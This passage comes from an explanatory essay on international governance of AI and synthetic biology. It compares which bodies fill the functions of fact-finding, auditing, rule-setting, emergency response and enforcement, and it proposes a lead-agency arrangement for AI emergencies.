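| A crisis is too big for one country | Joint action to suspend experiments, stop a model's use or freeze money | The WHO's emergency committee |
| States and companies are in dispute | Binding mediation and arbitration | The World Trade Organization's dispute system |
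| Poorer countries can't afford to take part | Development funds and long-term training | The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects |

The proposals would also match the level of talks to the danger. Experts would handle routine risks, while ministers or heads of government would handle risks that threatened whole societies. This is sensible because technical staff can exchange information every week without waiting for a summit, but they can't order a company to stop training a model.

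The plan covers all five functions, which neither of Suleyman's bodies does alone, but it is weakest on enforcement. Zeng and colleagues suggest linking violations to a country's international reputation, which might influence a small state that needs foreign partners but would hardly deter a great power that expected a decisive lead. They mention binding conventions but don't explain how the UN would apply one to the United States or China, which can both veto Security Council action. The trade system they admire also has trouble with enforcement, because the United States has blocked appointments to its appeals body for years, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear new cases. A losing government can therefore prevent a final ruling by appealing.

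Zeng and colleagues criticise exclusive "small cliques" and want the UN at the centre of AI governance, yet they praise China's proposal for WAICO as a contribution to the global effort. China then launched WAICO outside the UN with 29 founding members. A separate organisation can cooperate with the UN, but creating one adds to the fragmentation that Zeng and colleagues want to reduce.

### Which functions are still empty

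The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty protects human rights and democracy but lets governments exempt national security work. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose AI models under its AI Act. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from making biological weapons but has no inspectors.

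| Function | AI | Synthetic biology |
|---|---|---|
| Establish facts | **Filled** for published research by the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report; **partly filled** for unreleased models by national institutes | **Partly filled** by the WHO, IBBIS and national agencies |
| Audit | **Partly filled** by national institutes and private auditors, mostly with companies' consent | **Partly filled** by American tests of screening systems and suppliers, once the new policy takes effect |
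| Set rules | **Partly filled** by company pledges, EU law and a human rights treaty | **Partly filled** by the weapons ban, international standards and national rules |
| Respond to emergencies | **Empty** worldwide, although the United States and China have a channel for incidents | **Partly filled** by the WHO for outbreaks, but not for stopping a dangerous supplier |
| Enforce | **Empty** worldwide; the EU and national governments can act on their own territory | **Empty** worldwide; the United States can withdraw research money |

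Some people will see the overlapping bodies in this table as a healthy system. The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor made a similar case for climate policy in 2011, arguing that a loose set of institutions can be more flexible than a single comprehensive one. If one body stalls, another can continue. For AI, a single organisation might also lose either the United States or China completely. The United States takes part in the institutes' network but opposes the UN panel, while China supports the panel but isn't in the network.

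Overlap between bodies is especially useful for establishing facts. If three bodies each independently have a 60% chance of noticing a dangerous ability in a new model, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94%. Duplicate reports cost some money, but they make it harder for a government to suppress a finding it dislikes.

In an emergency, extra bodies can make action less likely, a problem economists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose stopping a crisis is worth 10 to each body, and the one that acts loses 3 in money and political trouble. A body that is solely responsible will act, since it gains 7. If there are two, each may hope the other will act. Acting and waiting are equally attractive when each body expects a 30% chance that the other will do nothing. If both stay out with that probability, the chance that nobody acts is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. With five bodies,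 the same reasoning gives 22%.

The calculation assumes that the bodies can't agree beforehand on who will act. Aid organisations faced a similar difficulty in disaster relief, and from 2005 the UN and its partners gave each type of need a lead agency, such as the WHO for health. As the "provider of last resort", the lead agency must try to fill any gap that others leave, if it has enough money and safe access.

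Governments could make the same arrangement for AI without merging the existing bodies. Several institutes could test a suspect model, while one named office would have to warn every affected country and arrange help for those that couldn't cope. The office could begin with a duty roster, a contact in each government and a modest fund. It would still have to ask the US or Chinese government to restrict a model made in that country, so both governments would need to agree in advance on what evidence would oblige them to act.
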